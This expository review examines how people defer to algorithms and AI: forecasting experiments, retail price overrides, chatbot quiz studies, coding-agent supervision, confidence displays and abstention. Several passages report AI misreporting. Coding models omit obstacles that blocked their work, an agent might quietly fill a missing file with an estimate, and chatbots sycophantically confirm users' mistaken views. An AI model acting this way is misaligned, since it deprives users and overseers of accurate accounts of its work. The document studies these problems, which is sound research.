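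Suppose 80% of planners use the algorithm in the predictable market but only 50% use it in the unpredictable one. The average error in the unpredictable market is then 12.5, compared with 11 if 80% had kept using the algorithm. A hospital or retailer that measured only how often its planners accepted the AI's errors would see an improvement, even though its forecasts had become worse.

The example also favors the person by assuming that she hits the target half the time. People in the experiments believed that their own predictions were more likely to be perfect, but they may have been wrong. If outcomes cluster around a single peak and fall away evenly on both sides, a forecast at the peak has both the smallest average error and the best chance of being exactly right. Someone who rejects that forecast because she hopes to be exactly right is then mistaken about her chances.

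When outcomes are lopsided, people who want a prediction to be exactly right may reject the one a standard model makes. In another of Dietvorst's studies, people learned how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had. The average was 3.2, the median was 4 and the most common number was 5. About 68% of people predicted 5 or very close to it for the next flower. When other participants chose between three models that predicted these three numbers, 61% picked the one that predicted 5 and only 13% the one that predicted 3.2. A model that minimises squared error would predict 3.2, which can never be exactly right because spotted petals are counted in whole numbers.

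People who did better on a short numeracy test were more likely to predict the most common outcome, so confusion about the numbers doesn't seem to explain the choice. Whether the preference is harmful depends on the consequences of being wrong. It suits an office sweepstake, where only the exact answer wins, much better than a hospital, where being 30 beds short is far worse than being 3 short.

The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes Dietvorst and Bharti's conclusion that better technology alone won't persuade people to use algorithms in inherently uncertain domains. Improving an algorithm can't remove uncertainty that is in the world itself. The conclusion is less secure where algorithms can still improve, because a better one would be exactly right more often.

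### When people lean on algorithms instead

Other evidence shows that people rely on algorithms more as tasks get harder. In one task, people estimate the size of a crowd in a photograph, see an algorithm's estimate and then revise their own. They move further towards the algorithm's estimate for large crowds than for small ones. They also move further towards advice labelled as an algorithm's than towards the same advice labelled as the average guess of 5,000 people, and this difference is greater for large crowds.

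This may not contradict Dietvorst and Bharti, because the two kinds of difficulty are different. The number of people in a photograph of a 4,000-person crowd is fixed. A person has almost no chance of counting them at a glance, but might reasonably expect software to come close. When the outcome depends on chance, the software can't come close either. People who want a near-perfect answer would then favor the algorithm for counting the crowd and avoid it for predicting the chance outcome.

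If that is right, people respond sensibly when a task is hard only for them, but overreact when uncertainty makes the algorithm look fallible too. The crowd-photograph results are weak evidence about what happens when an AI gets worse, because the experimenters chose the advice and its accuracy did not depend on the size of the crowd.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) also found people quite willing to take advice from algorithms. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, attributed either to an algorithm or to other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. Participants also gave the algorithm's advice more weight when they forecast the ranking of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would like another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues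 asked 119 researchers to predict the last of these results, and on average the researchers expected participants to give more weight to advice from people.

Participants who found the man's weight harder to judge did not rely on the advice more. But everyone saw the same photograph, so this doesn't show whether the same person would rely on advice more for a hard photograph than for an easy one.

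People can also rely too little on algorithms even when they prefer them to people. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the algorithm's estimate as drawing on the guesses of 314 people. Participants should have given an average of that many guesses nearly all the weight, but they gave it a weight of only 0.34.

### Choosing a forecaster and adjusting a forecast

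Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from how they measure reliance. Dietvorst and Bharti's participants chose whose predictions to use, while most of Logg and colleagues' participants saw a number and decided how far to move their own estimate towards it. A planner who moves 60% of the way to a model's forecast (a weight of advice of 0.6) relies on the model quite heavily. But if she had to choose between the model's forecast and her own, she might choose her own, and an experiment that offered only that choice would count her as rejecting the model.

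Logg and colleagues also asked 403 people to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers and to choose in advance whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the choice was between a statistical model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. So some of what looks like a dislike of algorithms is attachment to one's own judgment, though most people in this experiment still preferred the model.

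Those participants had never seen the model make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey) tested how people choose after they have seen a model make mistakes. In the first study, 361 people predicted how well business students had done from their application files. Some first saw the results of 15 practice forecasts made by a statistical model, by themselves, or by both. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. Across five studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

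This could make reliance lower where error is higher, because people would abandon models faster in uncertain domains, where the models' visible errors are larger. But participants had to choose one forecaster for all ten students. Someone who noticed that the model did badly on applicants with unusual careers could not reject it for those applicants alone. If people at work also give up on a model altogether, their reliance falls equally in easy and hard cases, so they accept fewer of its errors but get no better at telling which cases it gets wrong.

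People also need feedback before they can react to an algorithm's mistakes. A shop owner learns within weeks whether a sales forecast was right, but someone who asks a language model about the chance of a war within five years may have to wait the full five years to find out. Logg and colleagues' results are probably the better guide for forecasts like that, since their participants had no record of the algorithm's mistakes.

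### Professional forecasters

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 members of the public with 70 American national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. Both groups gave a first answer, saw advice and then answered again. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm. Among those who received the algorithm's advice, the public's final forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'.

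Logg and colleagues concluded that the professionals' reluctance had cost them accuracy. The three forecasting questions are a weak basis for a general lesson, though, because the advice was poor on one of them. The Brier scores below measure the squared error of a probability forecast on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2:

| Event | Forecast in the advice | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
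| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| A North American or European government, or the EU, imposes sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| Britain formally starts to leave the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The advice has an average score of 0.68, worse than the 0.50 a forecaster would have scored by saying 50% every time. The sanctions came on 29 December 2016, two days before the deadline, so the advice could easily have looked excellent. With so few events, whether reluctance to follow the advice looks like stubbornness or good judgment can depend on luck. To test whether professionals defer more when the future is less certain, researchers would need many more questions, sorted in advance by how much experienced forecasters disagree about them.

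### Managers who override the model

Businesses let managers override models because models can make absurd mistakes. Software that set prices by tracking competitors once listed a textbook at $23 million. Most overrides are less clear-cut, and a manager often has to guess whether she has information that the model lacks.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* gives the best evidence on where this discretion helps. A car parts retailer let its merchants override a data-driven tool, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides lowered profits for mature and declining products but raised them for products whose sales were still growing.

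That is roughly what one would expect if the tool is weaker on newer products, which have a shorter sales history, and merchants know things about them that aren't yet in the data. But one can't tell from the profits whether merchants overrode the tool more often for newer products. Suppose they overrode 30% of its recommendations for every kind of product, and each override gained $10 on a growing product and lost $10 on any other. If the tool made one recommendation for each of 100 products, and 20 of those products were growing, overrides would gain $60 on the growing products and lose $240 on the rest. Overrides would help on the products where the tool was weak, even though merchants relied on it equally for all products. The retailer could keep the $60 and avoid the loss by allowing overrides only for growing products.

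In a 2008 pilot at the fashion chain Zara, a tool that recommended clearance prices raised revenue by almost 6%, but managers often ignored its recommendations after the company introduced it more widely in 2010. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed seven clearance campaigns. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers were 2.3% more likely to deviate from the recommended price for each additional week that the stock was expected to last.

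A product that will take longer to sell requires a forecast further into the future, which is usually harder, so the managers might have been sensibly cautious where the tool was weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca favour another explanation, that managers paid too much attention to unsold stock and too little to revenue, which the tool was maximising. Their old way of setting prices had also focused on how quickly stock would run out. Two changes to the display support this explanation. Showing managers the revenue figure had no significant effect by itself, but when Zara added a reference point to make it easier to interpret, franchise managers followed the tool 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%.

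In the countries with Zara's own stores, each extra price a manager had to set went with a 6.8% increase in the probability of deviating from the tool's recommendation. In the timed puzzles described earlier, by contrast, hurried people copied the AI more. The difference may be that the puzzle-solvers had no routine to fall back on, whereas Zara's managers had years of practice with a simple rule of their own. Franchise managers, who ran stores that Zara did not own, showed a weak tendency to follow the tool more when they had more prices to set. Busy people seem to do whatever takes the least effort, which isn't always following the AI.

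### Giving the model the same weight everywhere

People may also fail to change their reliance at all. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tested whether people who average their own forecast with an algorithm's give the algorithm the same weight even when they have useful information that it lacks. Participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended towards a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. They followed the algorithm too closely when they had important information that it lacked, and not closely enough when they didn't.

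To see why no single weight works, imagine a planner whose own forecasts are always 10 units too low. The model predicts sales of 100 for each of two products. She has no special information about one of them, but knows that a rival has recalled its version of the other, which will add 60 sales. Her own forecasts are 90 and 150, and actual sales turn out to be 100 and 160:

| Her method | Error without a recall | Error with a recall |
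|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.2 on the model | 8 | 20 |
| Weight of 0.5 on the model | 5 | 35 |
| Weight of 0.8 on the model | 2 | 50 |
| Model's forecast, plus 60 for the recall | 0 | 0 |

If a forecaster gives the model a constant weight, the covariance between her reliance and the model's error is zero. With a weight of 0.5, she still takes on half of the model's 60-unit error. She doesn't adjust her reliance when the model is weak, whereas the participants who switched to their own forecasts under uncertainty overreacted.

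In the last row, the planner starts from the model's forecast and changes it only for what the model couldn't have known. In another experiment in the same paper, prompting people to work this way reduced error by 34%. Telling people which information the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even when they couldn't see how it combined that information. Both remedies depend on people having a specific reason to depart from the model, because a planner can't work out from a vague sense that the market is volatile whether to raise or lower the forecast.

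The same arithmetic applies to a weather forecaster who uses an AI model trained on past weather. She might reasonably give it a weight of 0.7 because it beats her other sources on ordinary days. But record-breaking heat is hotter than anything in the local record, so the model could underestimate it. Suppose the model's forecast is 5 degrees too low on such a day, and her own estimate, based on a physical simulation of the atmosphere, is 2 degrees too low. At her usual weight, her combined forecast is 4.1 degrees too low (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5). If she cut the weight to 0.2, it would be 2.6 degrees too low. To do that in time, she would have to know from earlier heatwaves that the model tends to underestimate the heat by more than her other sources do.

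## Do users of language models defer most where the answers are least reliable?

A weather forecaster can look up how her model did in past heatwaves, but someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure tax rule usually has no such record. The wording of the answer also gives little sign of whether it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models state made-up content in the same fluent and often confident language as correct content, and that they can't reliably express uncertainty. Citations, tidy structure and assertive phrasing make an answer look expert whether or not it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues mention one incident in which lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that did not exist.

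This does limited harm on an easy question, because the user knows enough to notice a mistake, but on an obscure one she may have little besides the wording to go on. A false sentence looks like a true one, unlike the failed diagrams in the experiment described earlier, which were visible at a glance.

If a chatbot also errs more often on obscure questions, the covariance between acceptance and error is positive, as at Hospital A in the earlier example. But experiments so far have shown much more about how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers than about which questions it gets wrong.

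### When neither the person nor the AI knows

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Texts online rarely mention such details, so a model trained mostly on text is likely to make up an answer. Step 3.5 Flash, the model in these experiments, was wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

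The five experiments varied how people got the AI's advice and what a mistake cost them:

- In Study 1a, participants in the AI group could send each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. Study 1b replaced the live model with stored wrong answers.
- In Study 2, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Everyone rated their confidence after each question.
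- Study 3 dropped the confidence ratings and reminded people of the bonus before every question.
- Study 4 was like Study 3, but the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | | |
| Study 2, no bonus | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, bonus | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
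| Study 3, no bonus | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, bonus | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no bonus | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, bonus | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With an AI available, people almost stopped declining to answer. In Study 3 without a bonus, wrong answers rose from 40% of responses to 87%. About 30 of those 47 percentage points came from people answering when they would otherwise have declined, and the other 17 came from a fall in right answers. The AI therefore also led some people to answer wrongly when they would have been right without it.

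People were also much more confident with AI. In Study 2 without a bonus, average confidence rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it. Some of the increase could be because fewer people declined to answer, since those who declined presumably had little confidence. But even if all of them had reported zero confidence, the other responses without AI would have averaged only about 36.

The table also allows a rough comparison between people who would have answered correctly without the AI and people who would have said "I don't know". Without a bonus, access to the AI cut "I don't know" responses by 94% to 97% in Studies 2 to 4, but it cut right answers by 61% to 74%. If people who would otherwise have said "I don't know" mostly copied the AI, they deferred more readily than people who would have been right alone. Deference would then rise with AI error if the AI also did worse on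 the questions people couldn't answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because these are differences between groups and some people may have guessed instead of copying. Marcoccia and colleagues also counted blanks and random typing as "I don't know", so some of those responses may have come from people who didn't want to think and found it easy to copy an AI answer.

### Was it unreasonable to answer?

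Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain their results, because the AI was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that. They knew that the questions were hard for them and that a chatbot had an answer. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the question about Monica's vehicle but were often right on the others. Someone who copied the answers of a model that got five of the six right would score 83%, about three times what people scored alone. Deferring to the AI hurt participants in the experiment, but it could help them if the model were better.

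The bonus had equal gains and losses, so answering paid on average only if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 2, people with both the bonus and the AI had an average confidence of 73.5, so answering must have looked like a good bet. But at the rates in Study 3, the average person with the AI would lose about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents without it. A bonus can't do much to get people to say "I don't know" again while they believe the AI's answer is probably right.

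In Study 3, people consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 questions out of six with the bonus and 5.27 without it. The bonus raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points in Studies 2 to 4 when the AI was available. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the bonus's effect on how often people declined, but found no sign of this. They didn't record whether people looked for answers elsewhere, so part of the gain in accuracy could come from web searches.

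None of this shows whether people defer more on hard questions than on easy ones, because there were no easy questions. The AI also got nearly all six questions wrong, so there was almost no variation in error rate to compare with acceptance. Marcoccia and colleagues report that the effect held for both widely seen and obscure films. The three stronger models all failed on the hardest question, so their error rate probably does rise with obscurity, but that is weak evidence because it comes from a single question. Nobody measured how often people accepted those models' answers.

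### Right advice, wrong advice and "cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used problems that people could in principle solve themselves, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Unlike the trials with physicians described earlier, their experiments measured how often people followed right and wrong advice separately:

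| | Right without AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** (359 people) | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| **Study 2** (485 people) | | | |
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 30 seconds per problem | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| **Study 3** (450 people) | | | |
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

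The last two columns include only problems on which people consulted the chatbot, which was about half of them.

Many people who followed the chatbot's wrong advice would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. In Study 1, accuracy was 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong, 14.3 points lower than without it. People consulted it on 53% of those problems. Assuming it had no effect on people who didn't consult it, wrong advice reduced the number of right answers by about 27 per 100 consultations (14.3 ÷ 0.53). People followed the advice in about 80 of those 100, so roughly a third of the wrong answers they accepted replaced right ones. The rest would probably have been wrong without any AI.

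A similar problem affects the apparent benefit of the bonus and feedback in Study 3. People earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They then followed wrong advice much less often and right advice slightly more often. Shaw and Nave take this as evidence that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender.

But people who solve a problem themselves will agree with right advice and disagree with wrong advice even if they have become no better at checking an AI. Without AI, 64.2% of people with the bonus and feedback answered correctly, compared with 42.4% of people without them. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 45.5% and 30.7% respectively, similar relative drops of 29% and 28%. These estimates are rough because each person answered only one problem without AI, leaving a margin of about 6 percentage points either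 way on each unaided score. Still, the simplest explanation is that people with the bonus and feedback thought harder or looked up the answers, which helped them with or without the chatbot.

People did not consult the AI more under the 30-second limit, even though the limit cut their unaided accuracy by about 14 points. They opened the chatbot on 49.9% of problems with the limit and 53.9% without it, and followed its wrong answers about equally often. Perhaps typing a question and reading the reply used up too much of the 30 seconds. Advice that appears unasked takes less time to use, which may be why people copied it more under time pressure in the alien-medicine puzzles. People under the limit followed right advice less often, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people told right advice from wrong.

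The researchers set the AI's error rate themselves, as in most of the time-pressure experiments described earlier, so the results can't show whether people accept more wrong answers where a model naturally makes more errors.

### When the model picks up the user's mistake

Some people in Shaw and Nave's experiments were much easier to mislead than others. In Study 1, participants whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a short reasoning test had about 77% lower odds. Deference and error can therefore covary across groups of users as well as across types of question. If a model also gives worse answers to the people who check it least, for instance because they describe their problems less clearly, accepted errors will be concentrated in that group.

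A chatbot user's own message can also cause the error. Ibrahim and colleagues discuss sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user, and suggest that people are especially likely to treat an answer as accurate when it matches what they already believe. Mistaken users may therefore get wrong answers more often and be more likely to accept them.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions in which users state their own view:

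| | User's view is right (700) | User's view is wrong (300) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 5% | 35% |
| Wrong answers | 35 | 105 |
| Share that users accept | 30% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10.5 | 94.5 |

Users accept 105 wrong answers in total. Multiplying the averages would predict only 67, so more than a third of the accepted errors come from the covariance. Most of these users already held the mistaken view, and the model failed to correct it and probably made them surer of it. A measure that counts only right answers abandoned after bad advice would miss these cases.

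Stress could also raise deference and error together. Imagine a frightened man who writes, "It's just a pulled muscle, isn't it?" about a pain in his chest. His wording invites agreement, and fear may make him less willing to question a reassuring reply. If he were calmer and didn't suggest a diagnosis, he might get a better answer and be more sceptical of it. But fear need not raise the error rate, because a model might treat an alarming message more cautiously and tell him to call an ambulance.

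Researchers can test whether a model's accuracy falls under certain conditions without recruiting anyone. They can give a model several versions of the same medical questions, changing only the emotion, the quality of the English or the belief that the user expresses, and compare the error rates. Testing whether people defer more under those conditions takes more work, because people who are actually upset, or who struggle with the language of the reply, would have to judge both right and wrong answers. Using actors or simulated users instead would only show how the researchers imagine such people behave.

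### Decisions with no answer key

Some decisions that experts make with AI have no agreed right answer. For example, an analyst may have to choose between two reasonable ways of adjusting for missing data when the evidence favours neither. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert makes the important decisions.

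In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of things like policies and treatments. Each analysed a dataset with the coding agent Claude Code and recommended whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. For four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. Participants didn't know that the agent had been assigned options to favour.

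They went with the agent's lean on 86% of the analytical decisions. Someone who ignored the agent would match a coin flip half the time, so not all of that is influence. If the agent settles a share $d$ of the decisions and has no effect on the rest, then

$$d + \frac{1-d}{2} = 0.86$$

which gives $d = 0.72$. The agent therefore settled about 72% of these decisions. The coin flip makes this an unusually clean estimate, because it rules out the possibility that the analysts and the agent simply had similar training and would have agreed anyway. The agent's lean also increased the chance that people abandoned a side they had already taken, by 53 percentage points.

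The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, about 17 points, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the leans on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Much of the agent's influence may therefore have come earlier, through the choice of methods and the reading of the evidence, and a manager who asked only whether the analyst had made the final recommendation herself would miss it.

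Reading the analysts' explanations would not have helped much either. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Some may have found the agent's arguments convincing rather than simply deferring to it, but the results don't distinguish between the two.

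Both options were defensible, so following the agent was never a mistake, and the experiment has no error rate to compare with the 86%. It also had no clear-cut decisions, so it doesn't show that experts defer more when the evidence is ambiguous. A follow-up could include decisions where the evidence favours one side weakly, moderately or strongly, and have the agent favour the wrong side in some of them. If analysts followed the agent almost as often when the evidence clearly pointed the other way, ambiguity would not explain their deference.

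Even deference that looks harmless can cause trouble when many people use the same model. In the experiment, different agents leaned in different directions, but a commercial model may lean the same way for everyone. If 100 teams who would otherwise split evenly on a decision followed a shared lean as often as these analysts did, 86 would end up on one side. If that side later proved wrong, most of the teams would have made the same mistake, and a reviewer consulting the same model might well have approved it.

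### Supervising coding agents

When an agent works for an hour and then reports back, the user sees a finished product and a summary, and may never learn what went wrong along the way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests these models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

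An omission like this could make deference rise with error even if users were equally careful with every task. Suppose an agent can't find a sales file and fills the gap with an estimate. The missing file makes the result less reliable, and if the agent's report doesn't mention this, the user loses the most obvious reason to check. Disclosing the problem wouldn't make the result more reliable, but it would alert the user to check it.

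Records of real use give some idea of how supervision changes with difficulty. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Users interrupted the agent more often as their goals became more complex, and the agent's requests for clarification rose even faster. On the most complex goals, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study.

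People who interrupt more on hard tasks are not simply deferring more as work gets harder. But an interruption is a poor stand-in for a caught mistake, since people also interrupt to add a detail or change their minds. More interruptions can even go with worse supervision if mistakes increase faster, as in this invented example:

| | Simple goals | Complex goals |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 1,000 | 1,000 |
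| Turns with a mistake | 40 | 160 |
| Turns the user interrupts | 50 | 70 |
| Interruptions that stop a mistake | 20 | 40 |
| Mistakes that get through | 20 (50%) | 120 (75%) |

Users interrupt 40% more often on complex goals here and catch twice as many mistakes, but they also miss a larger share of them. The covariance between acceptance and error is positive. Someone looking only at interruptions would wrongly conclude that users were more careful on complex goals.

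New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Cosmic reports that this share rises to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise over a similar period, from about 5% of turns to 9%, according to an unofficial summary on jc-aiwiki. Once users switch approval off, they have to interrupt to stop a bad action that they could otherwise have refused. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that experienced users catch more bad actions.

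According to the same summary, human interventions per session inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This could mean that the agent made fewer mistakes, that people paid less attention, or both. A company could find out by checking which of the agent's approved changes its engineers later had to repair, and sorting those changes by a measure of complexity fixed in advance. Software is better suited to this than medicine because version histories record who approved a change and what happened to it afterwards, though they would still miss bugs that nobody has found yet.

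*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) combined interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners to study how developers decide when to watch an agent closely. Practitioners understood agents mostly through what they could see, such as outputs, code changes and the agent's visible reasoning. They decided what to permit based on a task's scope, risk and familiarity, and whether it suited an agent. They reported adjusting their oversight according to the task's importance and complexity, the agent's record and the time available.

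Most of these rules are sensible, but several are based on how much damage a mistake would do, not how likely it is. A developer who watches an agent closely when it touches the payment system may let it run freely on an obscure internal tool, where it might make more mistakes but do less damage with each one. That could produce a positive covariance between deference and error and still be a good use of her attention. An agent's past record is also a weak guide to its performance on a new kind of task, as with any distribution shift. The rules also come from developers' own accounts, which may differ from what they do when a deadline is close.

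Looser supervision can also have causes unrelated to agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents began contributing. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributed the change to wider trends in software development. The developers who worked with agents wrote about 77% longer descriptions of proposed changes, and their testing improved slightly.

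The comparison group may have included AI-assisted work, since its developers could have used chatbots that left no trace in the repository. Longer descriptions aren't necessarily a sign of care, because an agent can write them. Awan's data cover reviews in general, but a reviewer could become more permissive overall and still be strict with the changes most likely to contain a mistake.

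## Can an AI warn people or step back when it is likely to be wrong?

Some AI systems can estimate how likely each of their answers is to be right. A hospital could use these estimates to put a warning beside doubtful readings, or to hide those readings and let the radiologist work alone. At Hospital A in the earlier example, staff accept 64 wrong readings per 1,000 scans, and 48 of those are on the 200 hard scans. A warning that halved their acceptance rate on hard scans, from 80% to 40%, would cut accepted errors from 64 to 40. It would also bring the covariance to zero, because staff would accept the same share of errors on hard scans as on routine ones. Hiding the AI's readings of hard scans would leave only the 16 accepted errors on routine scans.

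But hiding readings can leave patients worse off. Suppose each scan is either normal or abnormal and staff accept every correct AI reading. With the AI's help, they get 48 of the 200 hard scans wrong. Without it, they would get 100 wrong if they read half correctly, and 40 wrong if they read 80% correctly. Hiding the readings helps only if staff would read more than 76% of the hard scans correctly on their own.

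### Pilots with a confidence display

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether pilots use an aid better when they can see how confident it is. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a confidence level that changed with the situation.

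Pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) adds that the aid was 70% reliable overall, and that pilots without the display made twice as many errors and were more likely to follow the aid when they shouldn't have, especially when they were busy. The display therefore seems to have reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Price gives no matching result for right advice, so the pilots may have rejected more of that too, but the fall in stalls suggests that the display did more good than harm.

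The pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure that happened once per session, and everyone in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display did not demand extra attention. Price rightly objects that neither group could have done worse, so the result cannot show whether the display demanded extra attention.

This test was favourable for two reasons. A pilot can feel an aircraft responding badly and change course, whereas a radiologist may wait years to learn that she was wrong. McGuirl and Sarter also defined system confidence as the system's accurate prediction of its own accuracy, which a real system may not be able to make.

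### Warnings that people ignore

Price ran an experiment in which an automated aid recommended prescription drug plans. People who saw the aid's confidence level did no better than people who didn't, and trusted the aid no more or less. They received feedback after every choice, so they may have judged the aid by its record instead.

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which people could let a drone find potholes automatically or inspect the road themselves. Partway through, the weather turned bad. Participants could see and hear the change, and an indicator showed that the automatic inspection had become much less reliable. People who had only the indicator did not significantly change how often they took over, even though they would have done better by hand. Other groups also received a cue when they seemed to be relying on the drone too much.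 These groups were better at telling good inspections from bad ones in the bad weather, but the difference was significant only for a verbal cue, and no group was significantly more accurate overall.

A reminder to be careful isn't always enough either. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, whenever the trust of people managing uncrewed vehicles was misplaced, the system told them to take their time and check the display. The message did not improve their accuracy, but a display that gave more information about the advice did. The word "Verify" had been just as ineffective in Skitka's flight task.

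People leave some errors uncorrected even when a model's warnings are perfect. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, asked 130 people to correct a model that labelled pictures of cats and dogs. Each round showed 15 pictures for 18 seconds. The model always got five wrong, and all five had a yellow border that meant low confidence. One group saw errors on cats and dogs, while the other saw errors on animals the model had never learned to classify, such as squirrels.

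People corrected an average of 4.57 of the five errors on cats and dogs, missing about 9%, and 4.25 of the five on unfamiliar animals, missing 15%. They also spent slightly less time on the unfamiliar animals. Harris and colleagues suggest that these participants understood why the model was failing and became complacent, but warn that the difference is small and could be due to chance. Some participants checked every picture regardless of its border, which one of them thought defeated the purpose of the algorithm.

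### Abstention

An AI can be set to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold and to abstain otherwise. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version in which the model gives each possible answer a probability, and the highest probability counts as its confidence. Developers decide what share of cases the AI should answer, then use a separate set of cases to find the threshold that produces that share. If the target is 90% and the set contains 1,000 scans, they set the threshold so that the 900 most confident readings pass.

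In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, while people who didn't tended to accept less. When the AI always gave advice, the self-rated experts also accepted less of it over time, and abstention reduced this decline. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion.

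The advice was always sound and the AI abstained at random, so the experiment can't show whether abstaining keeps wrong advice from reaching people. It does show that abstaining on some cases can change how people treat advice on others. A real AI would still make mistakes above its threshold, and if people accepted its advice more often, they would accept more of those mistakes. If hiding the hard readings led Hospital A's staff to accept 50% of wrong routine readings instead of 40%, accepted errors would rise from 16 to 20, still far below the original 64.

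Mammogram readers took an unmarked film as reassurance, so a blank screen could easily look like a clean result when the AI withholds a reading. A hospital would also need a message stating that the AI had not given one.

A chatbot that declines to answer might also help people admit that they don't know. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having a polished answer available made people in their film quiz more willing to respond, but none of their experiments tested an AI that deliberately declined the hardest questions.

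### Learned deferral

Learned deferral can consider how well the person is likely to do as well as the AI's confidence, which is all that abstention considers. In one method that Pesenti and colleagues tested, developers train one model to classify cases and another to predict human errors. The system compares the two models' estimates for each case and sends the case to a person if the person's advantage is large enough. The AI decides the remaining cases alone.

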